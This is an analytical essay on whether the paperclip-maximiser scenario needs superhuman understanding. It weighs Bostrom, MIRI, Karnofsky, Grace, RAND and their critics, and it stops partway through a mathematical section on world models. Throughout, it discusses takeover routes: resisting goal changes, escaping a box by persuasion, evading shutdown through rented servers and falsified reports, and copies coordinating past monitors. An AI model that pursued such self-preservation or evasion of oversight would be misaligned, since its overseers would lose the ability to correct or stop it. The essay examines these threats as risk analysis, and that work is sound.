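# Does the paperclip maximiser scenario require superhuman understanding of the physical and human world, and can that be assessed?

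## The scenario and the assumption about understanding

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine whose sole final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To do this, it takes over the Earth and turns it into paperclip factories. Writers on artificial intelligence use the story to explain how a machine could do enormous harm without malice. The version people usually have in mind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The story also seems to rest on the assumption that the machine understands matter and people far better than anyone does, since it has to out-engineer and outwit a whole civilisation.

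### What Bostrom wrote

The paper mentions paperclips twice, for about a sentence each time. The first mention is in a list of ways artificial minds may differ from human ones. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Several pages later, Bostrom explains how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine starts transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

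The machine's resistance to having its goal changed follows from Bostrom's argument about friendly machines. Suppose a machine's top goal is X, and it could change itself to pursue Y. It judges the change by its current goal, and a future self that pursues Y would bring about less X, so it keeps X. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser facing reprogramming to care about staplers expects fewer paperclips afterwards, so it has a reason to prevent the reprogramming. The argument assumes that the machine has a definite, explicit top goal. Bostrom grants that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

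Bostrom defines a superintelligence on the first page of his 2003 paper as a mind that does far better than the ablest people at almost everything, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing and even there was not vastly better than the best players. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Bostrom says that superintelligences confined to particular domains would also be worth exploring, but he sets them aside. So the paperclip maximiser understands both physics and people better than any human because Bostrom chose to write about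 that kind of machine, and he does not argue that a less able one would fail.

Bostrom derives the machine's powers from the definition and writes most about new technology. A superintelligence would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee. His main example is molecular manufacturing, which means building objects molecule by molecule. This would yield very powerful computers, weapons probably capable of disarming a nuclear power, and self-reproducing probes that travel between the stars. The machine would also plan better than people, because it would know better which policies lead to which results and which means best serve a given aim. With both advantages, it might have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it.

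Even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might also persuade its handlers to release it. Bostrom cites "preliminary experimental evidence", a 2002 web page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about role-play games in which Yudkowsky played the machine. Because a human did the persuading, the games tentatively suggest that a captive machine might get out without superhuman social skill.

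Another advantage in the paper is that artificial minds are software and so are easy to copy. Once the hardware exists, an extra copy costs almost nothing. This advantage doesn't require superior understanding, because a machine with the mind of an average engineer would also have it.

Bostrom calls the whole discussion a "cartoonish sketch". Erik Larson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (October 2026), argues that thought experiments of this kind reveal less about artificial intelligence than about human intuitions and fears. A thought experiment cannot provide evidence that a machine will have some ability, but evidence can bear on its assumptions once they are considered separately.

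### Goal, understanding and power

The story joins three properties of the machine: what it wants, what it understands, and what it can do with that understanding.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a good account of the difference between wanting and understanding. Prediction has one standard, what actually happens, so two minds that start from the same information will tend towards the same predictions as they improve. Steering, meaning choosing actions that lead to some outcome, has no such standard, because the outcome can be anything. Generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, but their skill does not bring their aims closer together. Similarly, a machine could know everything a hospital administrator knows about people and use it to sell paperclips.

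On Bostrom's account, the machine would realise that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips. He even suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. But whether the machine acts on its makers' intentions depends on its goal. This answers the common objection that so clever a machine would surely realise what its makers wanted. The mistake in the story is the programmers', and the machine would not correct it just because it understood more.

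Understanding the world and pursuing goals are harder to separate in practice. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concedes that good prediction itself takes work, because someone who wants to know how a piece of the physical world behaves has to design experiments, build apparatus, and change plans if, say, the magnets turn out to be too weak. A system that understood the world deeply would probably have to be, to some extent, a goal-directed agent, one that chooses actions because they tend to bring about a certain result. Its goal would not necessarily be as simple or as permanent as making paperclips.

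Understanding and power are easier to separate. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes that power to knowledge that other people accumulated, and to money, trade and legal rights. An AI system might gain the knowledge by reading, but people could still refuse it money, trade and legal rights. The threat from a paperclip maximiser would therefore depend partly on whether it had a bank account and a fleet of robots or only a text channel and a suspicious supervisor.

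Bostrom expects technology and persuasion to close that gap. Grace sees no theoretical reason why greater intelligence should win out over other advantages, and observes that elephants do not rule gnats and that the cleverest people do not run the world. But she compares animals with other animals and people with other people, while Bostrom's definition puts the machine much further above the best human than one person is above another. Her comparisons make the step from understanding to power look uncertain, but they don't show that it fails.

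### Three readings of "superhuman understanding"

"Superhuman understanding" can mean at least three things. To see how they differ, suppose a machine runs an ordinary paperclip factory. Steel wire arrives on reels, the plant straightens, cuts and bends it, and a sales office finds buyers. The machine's goal calls for more wire, power and sites, and fewer people who can refuse it.

*Superiority across the board*, which Bostrom's 2003 machine has, means understanding nearly every field far better than any human does. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, is stricter, requiring that in every cognitive domain a superintelligence either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform so well that nobody could do better. Such a machine would find a way of making wire that no metallurgist had thought of, predict the planning authority's objections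 before the officials had formed them, and know which of its supervisors was likely to shut it down and what would change that supervisor's mind. According to *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leading AI companies want systems general enough to handle anything a human can, from theoretical physics to delicate social situations. That aim is also broad, but it sets a lower bar because the systems would only have to match humans, not far surpass them.

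*Superiority in some fields* means understanding a few decisive fields better than any human does, with ordinary or worse understanding elsewhere. The factory's machine might be brilliant at chemistry and at finding flaws in software, but mediocre at negotiating. It would lose arguments with suppliers and misjudge the mood of the town council. Whether it could still expand depends on whether its strengths can make up for its weaknesses, for example whether it can make materials that it failed to buy.

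Bostrom took up this possibility in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help a machine to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. One can lead to another, since a machine that excels at AI research might build the social skills it lacks. The guide also reports Bostrom's view that a "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated agent with no opponents, could take over much of the accessible universe with strength in only a few narrow areas. A paperclip maximiser would begin with billions of potential opponents, so to have a superpower it must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation at that skill, not just those of the best individual.

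A machine has *an advantage of numbers and speed* when it runs as very many copies that work fast and share what they learn, each with understanding no better than a skilled human's. If each copy of the factory's machine were as good as a competent plant engineer and thought ten times as fast, a hundred thousand copies would do a million engineer-years of thinking in a year, without any single copy having an idea beyond human reach. If one copy learned something at one furnace, the others could use it the same afternoon.

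Speed and numbers help with different work. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Numbers help when a task can be divided into parts, though communication between the parts reduces the gain. Neither speed nor numbers makes steel cool faster, so the copies would spend part of their million years waiting for it to cool.

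Grace's essay for AI Impacts points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. Grace concludes that we should not expect one machine somewhat cleverer than a person to match what a society does, and that much depends on the total amount of thinking AI systems contribute. They could probably take over the world if that total equalled the thinking of a million present-day civilisations, but probably not if it only slightly exceeded von Neumann's. This is a reason to think the workforce of copies is more dangerous than a lone genius with a modest lead.

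Such a workforce might fall outside the 2003 definition, which excludes corporations, although copies with the same goal and shared memories could be far better integrated than a company. By 2014 Bostrom had included systems of many smaller intellects as a form of superintelligence, which he called collective superintelligence.

### Terms for measuring understanding

A *world model* is whatever in an agent allows one to predict what will follow from an action in a given situation. Someone who cooks every day has a world model of their own kitchen. They know that the back ring runs hot and that milk left on it will boil over. They may never have put this into words, but it shows in when they reach for the pan. A world model can be excellent in one area and poor in another, so the factory's machine might predict furnaces almost perfectly but customers hardly at all.

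A *human baseline* is the performance of specified people under stated conditions, with which a machine's score is compared. To interpret the claim that a satnav finds its way across town "better than a driver", we need to know whether the driver was a tourist or had driven a taxi there for twenty years, and whether they had a map. The conditions include any tools people could use. Grace points out that an AI system that makes pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with AI art tools.

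The *predictability ceiling* is the best accuracy that any forecaster could reach with the obtainable information. Suppose people guess the colour of a ball drawn at random from a bag of 70 red and 30 blue balls, with each ball put back before the next draw. The best policy is to say "red" every time, which is right 70% of the time in the long run. Only more information, such as a look into the bag, would raise this ceiling, so a genius without it could do no better.

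*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. If 70% of draws are red and the rest blue, in random order, people who guess "red" at random 70% of the time and "blue" otherwise are right only 58% of the time. Always guessing "red" would be right 70% of the time, which is 12 percentage points better. Once somebody does that, the headroom is zero. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why headroom may be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well, like forecasting the weather far ahead.

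Headroom therefore differs from task to task, even within one factory. Grace reckons that the fork is already about 95% as good as a fork can be, and the same is presumably true of the paperclip. Mental arithmetic had a lot of headroom, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads, and calculators used it up. In bargaining, by contrast, a negotiator who is slightly better than the other side keeps winning, whether or not the deal as a whole can be improved.

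### Two questions

Bostrom's text makes superhuman understanding necessary by definition, so the useful question is how far a machine with less could get. Arbital says of AI alignment problems in general that "to suppose superintelligence is usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary", and the same may be true of the takeover in this scenario. Whether the assumption is plausible depends on how much room there is to improve on human ability in the fields a takeover would draw on. Grace guesses that there is a lot, though she calls it an open question.

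Whether anyone can test for such understanding before a machine has it, or at least before the machine uses it, may depend on how "superhuman" is read. To establish superiority across the board, examiners would have to compare the machine with the best people in practically every field, including fields where nobody knows the right answers. Superiority in some fields would take fewer tests, but someone would first have to know which fields are decisive. An ordinary examination could entirely miss an advantage of numbers and speed, because a single copy tested without a time limit would do about as well as one good engineer.

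## What each stage of the scenario needs the machine to know

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how present AI systems could come to threaten humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes one route that people fear, in which an AI system helps to build much stronger versions of itself before humans can understand it, but adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction. Dividing the paperclip scenario into stages makes it easier to see where the machine would have to know something that people don't and where ordinary competence might be enough, though it doesn't give us the odds either.

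### Five stages

The machine has to keep running, gain money and computers, deal with human opposition, run an industry without human workers, and convert matter on a large scale. These stages can overlap. For example, a company might give a machine control of its mines years before anyone thought of opposing it.

A program stops when somebody switches off the computers it runs on. To prevent that, the machine in the paperclip factory would need to know how servers, backups and passwords work, and what would make its supervisors suspicious. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) suggests two ways it could avoid being switched off. It could recruit people to rent servers in their own names, or exploit security flaws and falsify what its owners see, so that they believe it is still doing its job. Human fraudsters do similar things with an ordinary knowledge of computers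 and colleagues.

To earn money, the machine needs marketable skills. Karnofsky imagines copies with the skills of highly paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders, which would use their earnings to buy more hardware. Customers can rent server time without appearing in person, so the machine could pose as a customer or work through a human partner. It would have to know what buyers will pay for and how contracts work, as any small business owner does.

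Human opposition is harder to deal with, because opponents respond to what the machine does. The machine would need to know how governments, companies and armies make decisions, who might cooperate with it, and how to protect its own sites and equipment. A superior understanding of people might let it avoid a fight, and superior technology might let it win one. Without either, it would need enough copies, allies and equipment to match its opponents, or opponents who had come to depend on it too much to resist.

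Even after winning, the machine would depend on human labour. Paperclips need wire, wire needs a steel mill, and the mill needs ore, electricity and spare parts. The machine's own computers need chips from some of the world's most complex factories. People already know how to run all this, but the knowledge is scattered among millions of them and much of it has never been written down. In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace observes that people learn partly by copying habits and customs, and that a factory embodies knowledge which even its owner may not have. For this stage, human-level skill in every necessary trade matters more than brilliance in a few, because a machine that excelled at chemistry but couldn't repair a conveyor belt would run out of wire.

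The last stage has a slow version and a fast one. In the slow version, the machine expands mining and manufacturing of the kind people already have. If nothing limited its growth, one tonne of machinery that doubled every year would become about a billion tonnes after 30 years and would exceed the mass of the Earth after 73. Limits on materials, energy and cooling would slow it before then, but even an ordinary rate of growth could do a great deal if nobody stopped it. In the fast version, which MIRI warns about, self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste products and heat. Nobody has the technology for that, so people or machines would first have to understand materials or biology better than people do now.

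| Stage | Knowledge of matter | Knowledge of people | Reading that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | Computers, networks, power supply | What makes supervisors suspicious; who would help | Numbers and speed; a single capable copy if supervision is careless |
| Gain money and computers | A specialist's knowledge of some trade | What customers pay for; how contracts work | Numbers and speed |
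| Win or neutralise human opposition | Security, logistics, military equipment | How institutions decide; whom to persuade, deceive or deter | Disputed: numbers and speed if the copies rival a society, otherwise superiority in a decisive field |
| Run an industry without people | Mining, energy, chipmaking, repair, robotics | The unwritten know-how of workers | Numbers and speed, with human-level skill in every necessary trade and enough robots |
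| Convert matter on a large scale | Existing engineering for slow growth; new technology for fast growth | Almost none, once opposition has ended | Numbers and speed for the slow version, superiority in some fields for the fast one |

No stage clearly requires the machine to understand every domain better than humans do. But nobody has observed a machine attempting the whole sequence, so the last column is based on argument, and the third stage is the most contested.

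### The case for overwhelming superiority

MIRI expects the danger to come from AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It sees no reason for progress to stop near human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, went from knowing nothing about Go to beating every human player in three days. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding computer chips is easier than evolving a larger brain.

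These comparisons support the idea that a machine could pass quickly through the human range in a given skill, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so in every skill. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to determine who won each one. To get better at winning over town councils or running blast furnaces, a machine would have to wait for real councils and furnaces to respond.

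MIRI explains why superiority would be decisive by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard. People can be sure of losing to a good chess program, even one running on a laptop, without being able to predict its moves. MIRI thinks people would be at a greater disadvantage in the real world, because it allows far more kinds of move than chess does. Defenders might anticipate a hundred forms of attack and miss the one that came. A superior opponent would also hide its strength until it could win, and could prepare several attempts at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

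Chess players, however, start with the same pieces. A paperclip maximiser would start with very little, against opponents who hold nearly all the land, money, factories and weapons. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn would lose to most club players who had a full set. The analogy makes it plausible that a large enough advantage in understanding beats an opponent with equal resources, but we can't infer from it how large a shortage of resources such an advantage can overcome.

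MIRI's more detailed argument begins with what it calls a minimum: a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI expects such a nation to win a war for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. It acknowledges that experiments would still take time, but expects fast thinkers to need fewer of them. Designers of space probes already work this way, planning carefully and running cheap simulations because every real test is slow and expensive. Very small machines would also help, since they could carry out experiments and build things faster than human-sized machines.

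Each scientist in this imaginary nation thinks no better than a brilliant human. MIRI believes that a real superintelligence would also have better thoughts, but its comparison with the two armies does not depend on this. The argument therefore supports an advantage in numbers and speed at least as much as it supports superiority in every area. After enough weeks, the nation might know far more physics than anyone else. The machine would then have acquired superhuman understanding along the way, without needing it at the start. How soon this could happen would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments.

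A reader commenting on the MIRI essay objects that its overall view depends on very fast growth in ability. If the nation of scientists took decades to assemble, people would have time to notice it and build defences, or to use its discoveries themselves.

### The case for numbers

Karnofsky accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but argues that the danger doesn't depend on one. Suppose an AI system can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so once it is developed, its owner can use the same computers to run a very large number of copies.

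Karnofsky takes figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes that training the system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the owner could instead run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is very rough, but if each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would still be 30 million of them, as many as the workforce of a large country.

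The copies could then earn money to buy or rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks their population could quickly reach billions. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to fear them, although none would be cleverer than our own experts.

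People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the copies, and suggests they would need a base where they could run servers and factories safely. They might get it through human allies, forged records or a deal with a government. If companies had already put AI systems in charge of robots and military equipment, the copies might be able to defend the base themselves. Restricting the number of copies might not help much. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world full of computers on which a single escaped system could multiply.

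This part of the argument is much less exact than the arithmetic. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown, and he gives examples, but he calls the details speculative. He also assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity. This is more plausible in the paperclip scenario than in others, because copies of one paperclip maximiser would all have the same goal. They would still have to coordinate without their owners noticing, which would be difficult if many of their messages passed through monitored computers.

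### A civilisation with tools

Both arguments have to account for Grace's point that people owe most of their power to society. The machine would face billions of people with organisations and tools, not one unaided human. According to Grace, somebody twice as clever as everyone else would use the same phones and aeroplanes as the rest of us, not ones twice as good, though they could perhaps afford more of them.

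This counts heavily against a lone machine with a modest lead, except on problems that one exceptional mind can solve and any number of ordinary ones can't. Grace imagines that several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Human society as a whole can't solve a 10 either, so the first machine to do so would be better than all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. If one of the decisive fields in a takeover worked like this, superiority in that field might count for more than a large workforce. This might be true of finding a new kind of flaw in widely used software, though it clearly isn't true of building a steel industry.

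MIRI's imaginary nation largely avoids Grace's objection, because it is itself a society. Karnofsky's copies avoid part of it. If they ran without a break, 300 million of them would work as many hours a year as about 1.3 billion people with full-time jobs. That would add enormously to the world's intellectual labour, much of which now goes into tasks like bookkeeping that would be no use in a conflict. But the copies' owners would have bought them to do accounts, design products and answer customers, and only the work the copies diverted to their own ends would help them take over. Grace points out that this share might be tiny at first, and that people might then gain long experience of handling attempts to seize power before the share grew.

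A government facing a hostile population of copies could also use other AI systems to search for intruders, guard networks and plan its response. Grace thinks that people using AI tools might do nearly as well as independent AI agents on large, important tasks, where the trouble of operating a tool hardly matters. She expects agents to have a bigger advantage when they must interact rapidly with people or respond to a quickly changing situation, which could easily be the case in a struggle over control.

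In reply to a similar objection, that AI systems in many different hands would balance each other, Karnofsky says he doesn't think this helps if the systems have their own goals and are willing to work together against people. The disagreement about numbers therefore depends largely on whose side the defenders' AI systems would be on. If those systems did what their operators asked, people would have plenty of copies working for them too, along with factories, armies and legal authority. If the systems joined the machine or quietly did their work badly, people would lose much of their ability to respond. Neither outcome requires any copy to understand the world better than a skilled person does.

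### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined an even more extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to one of them, Michael Vermeer, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for such a scenario. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

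The team concluded that a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, since existing arsenals could not reach everyone or ruin all the world's farmland. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, if only near the poles. But the researchers could not rule out extinction through engineered disease, although an AI system would have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. They also could not rule out extinction through the secret mass production of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, but not impossible.

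The team also identified four things an AI system would need. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing for long enough, and keep operating without human support. If it lacked any of the four, the attempt would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

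Only part of RAND's list concerns understanding. The objective depends on the system's goals, and people might simply give it control of a chemical plant. Persuasion and concealment do require it to understand people, and it might have to deceive inspectors in many countries for years, which most human conspiracies have not managed. Operating without human support, the fourth stage of the paperclip scenario, mainly requires robots and practical know-how. RAND's list doesn't name superhuman understanding as a requirement, but keeping such a secret worldwide might be impossible without it.

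The study covers takeover in less detail than extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By its count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. A machine that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. But the example depends on an army that was already in the country and could bomb other cities. A paperclip maximiser would need an equally credible threat.

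This criticism fits Bostrom's story well, because people die there when the machine turns their farmland and cities into factories to get materials, not because it sets out to exterminate them. The Observatory also asks why a machine much cleverer than the researchers would keep to the three methods they chose. That is a fair objection to any claim that AI could not cause extinction, but it can't show that a fourth method exists.

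### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any machine planning it. Grace describes a version of the argument in which AI systems slowly accumulate power and resources because they are better than people at getting them. Karnofsky expects companies to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. The systems would take part in business decisions, then operate vehicles and robots, and eventually perhaps drones and military aircraft.

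None of these systems would need to understand the world as a whole. One might track the price of wire, another predict which borrowers will repay their loans, and a third route lorries. Each would be good enough at its job for its owners to stop checking its work, and after some years there might be nobody left who could run the business without it. MIRI warns that shutting AI down would become increasingly costly as the economy came to depend on it. People might still have the legal right to refuse the next change, but refusing could leave shops without stock.

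Grace sees several obstacles. When an AI system does useful work, its owner normally gets the money, so the system has no wages to save or invest. Companies may also prefer a slightly less capable employee or tool if they can't be sure what the AI system is really trying to do. And the argument seems to prove too much, because it applies equally well to corporations. They pursue goals that are not quite human, seek power and do things no individual could do, but people have kept the resulting problems more or less under control.

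One possible explanation, which Grace mentions, is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside. An accountant can refuse to sign the accounts, and a worker can talk to a newspaper. A corporation would lose this restraint as AI systems replaced its staff, even if its goals and intelligence stayed the same. The comparison with today's corporations is therefore least reassuring for the companies that gradual automation would produce.

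Gradual loss of influence makes the third stage possible without a superior planner, but it wouldn't normally lead to a world full of paperclips. Thousands of systems with different tasks would pull the economy in different directions. One product could take over the Earth only if a single goal prevailed over the others.

### Whether the machine would know better

On Bostrom's account, the machine would know that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips and would do it anyway. Some critics think this makes the scenario inconsistent.

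In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) set out the usual argument for existential risk as two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it. The second is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise needs *general intelligence*, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities, while the second is about *instrumental intelligence*, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

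The difference matters because general intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. On the usual account, it can work out that it won't win if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it shouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad. Allowing it the first two thoughts but not the third seems arbitrary to them.

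The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the machine could certainly have the third thought, but that it can consider a claim without accepting it. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to believe that the moon is. If "bad" means "leading to fewer victories at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad in itself is false by the machine's standard. If "bad" means "reducing the world's total of pleasure minus suffering", the machine may agree with the claim and carry on anyway, because it is not trying to increase that total.

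Häggström doubts that there is any kind of intelligence beyond the instrumental kind, because he can't think of a mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal. Even giving up a goal can serve that goal, as in his example of a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and offers it a choice. If it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with any paperclips that turn up. The paperclip maximiser accepts because that leads to more paperclips.

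Häggström allows one important exception. If there are objective moral truths, as some philosophers believe, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels such an agent to act on them, then a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might well give up paperclips. All three claims are controversial, and he is sceptical that they hold together. But he admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like making paperclips. He concludes that the exception lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three claims were true, the objective morality might not require human survival.

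Häggström seems right to reply that knowing what people want differs from wanting it, and MIRI notes that an AI system can give the expected answers in an ethics test without having human values. But this shows only that a machine can have both great understanding and a terrible goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers on AI risk for moving from this possibility to the much stronger claim that hostile goals are likely.

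Richard Loosemore raises a different difficulty in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He discusses a dispute about an imaginary AI that learns in training to value smiling human faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose work prompted the example, asked how a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. One remedy would be for the machine to check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky, who invented the example, answered that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might find it most effective to rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that had to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anybody.

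Loosemore thinks that such stories depend on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The machine reaches a conclusion and then refuses to reconsider it, even when its makers explain that the conclusion comes from a design error. But a very intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its information is incomplete, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its calculations short. Loosemore considers it incoherent for a machine to know this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human minds do.

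The criticism is strong when the machine's goal refers to human wishes. If a machine is supposed to make people happy, their protests are good evidence that it has misunderstood its goal. The paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't refer to human wishes, so it could accept correction about facts without accepting correction about its goal. If an engineer warned it that a new furnace would explode, it ought to listen, because an explosion would reduce the number of paperclips. If the engineer said that nobody wanted any more paperclips, it could agree and still keep the furnace running.

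Loosemore's other point, that nobody has to build a mind around one explicit goal, is a stronger objection to the paperclip story. Grace describes AI systems that behave like someone trying to make a company profitable. They plan and forecast, but they don't look for every possible way to increase its profits, because that isn't the pattern of behaviour they learned. Such a system might understand people extremely well and still not try to take over the world. She thinks it is unclear whether commercial pressure favours these systems or more single-minded ones.

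A single-minded machine would first have to know what a paperclip is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples would count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap at once. He also asks about clips that look just like ordinary ones but could never hold paper, because the machine had turned all the paper and people into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason to keep offices and office workers, and becomes much less threatening.

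Petersen argues that programmers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, even for paperclips. The machine would have to learn its goal by making its beliefs and aims fit together, and he thinks this reasoning could lead it towards ethics. He acknowledges the objection that an agent might be perfectly consistent and still want to maximise suffering.

His argument is about complex goals, and he treats simple ones as a separate problem. Programmers might avoid most of his questions by defining a paperclip crudely, for example as any piece of steel wire that matches a given template to within a tenth of a millimetre, whether or not anyone could use it. A machine with that goal could recognise a paperclip without knowing anything about offices, and it would have no reason to preserve paper for the clips to hold.

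## Mathematical results on whether capable agents must model their world

A machine with a crude template could recognise a paperclip without understanding much else. To cover the Earth with paperclips, it would need plans of thousands of steps and would have to judge what each step was likely to lead to. That seems to require a good world model, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, with no internal description of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model. Engineers have since trained many versatile AI systems without building a model into them.

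In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an accurate model of its world. This holds regardless of the agent's design or training.

### States, actions and goals

The theorem treats the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. In the paperclip factory, one state might be "wire loaded in the bending machine" and one action "run the machine at full speed". If the wire jams three times in ten, P for a jam is 0.3. Anyone with the full table of these probabilities could simulate the factory under any series of actions. Richens and colleagues call such a table a world model if it is accurate to within a stated error.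 Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that it also covers video generators and learned simulators, and that a useful model can leave out most details.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Several goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in it. An agent may also have a choice of sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. Which one the robot should attempt depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard it is to find an engineer.

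The theorem applies to an imperfect agent if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and never chooses at random. The world must have a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and a route from every state to every other.

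### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose an examiner tests what the robot knows about jams by setting it a goal with two options. It can press a red button and then run the bending machine at full speed ten times with at most two jams, or press a green button and then do ten such runs with more than two jams. It can take as long as it likes to clear the machine between runs. The robot can't influence the jams, so its only real decision is which button to press.

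If P is 0.3, ten runs produce at most two jams about 38% of the time and more than two about 62% of the time, so the best possible agent presses green. The examiner then raises the limit from two jams to three. Ten runs produce at most three jams about 65% of the time, so the agent presses red. The agent changes buttons at the median number of jams, three, and the examiner can infer that P is near 0.3 without opening the robot or watching the bending machine. More runs give a finer estimate. With 1,000 runs, the agent would change buttons at a limit of about 300.

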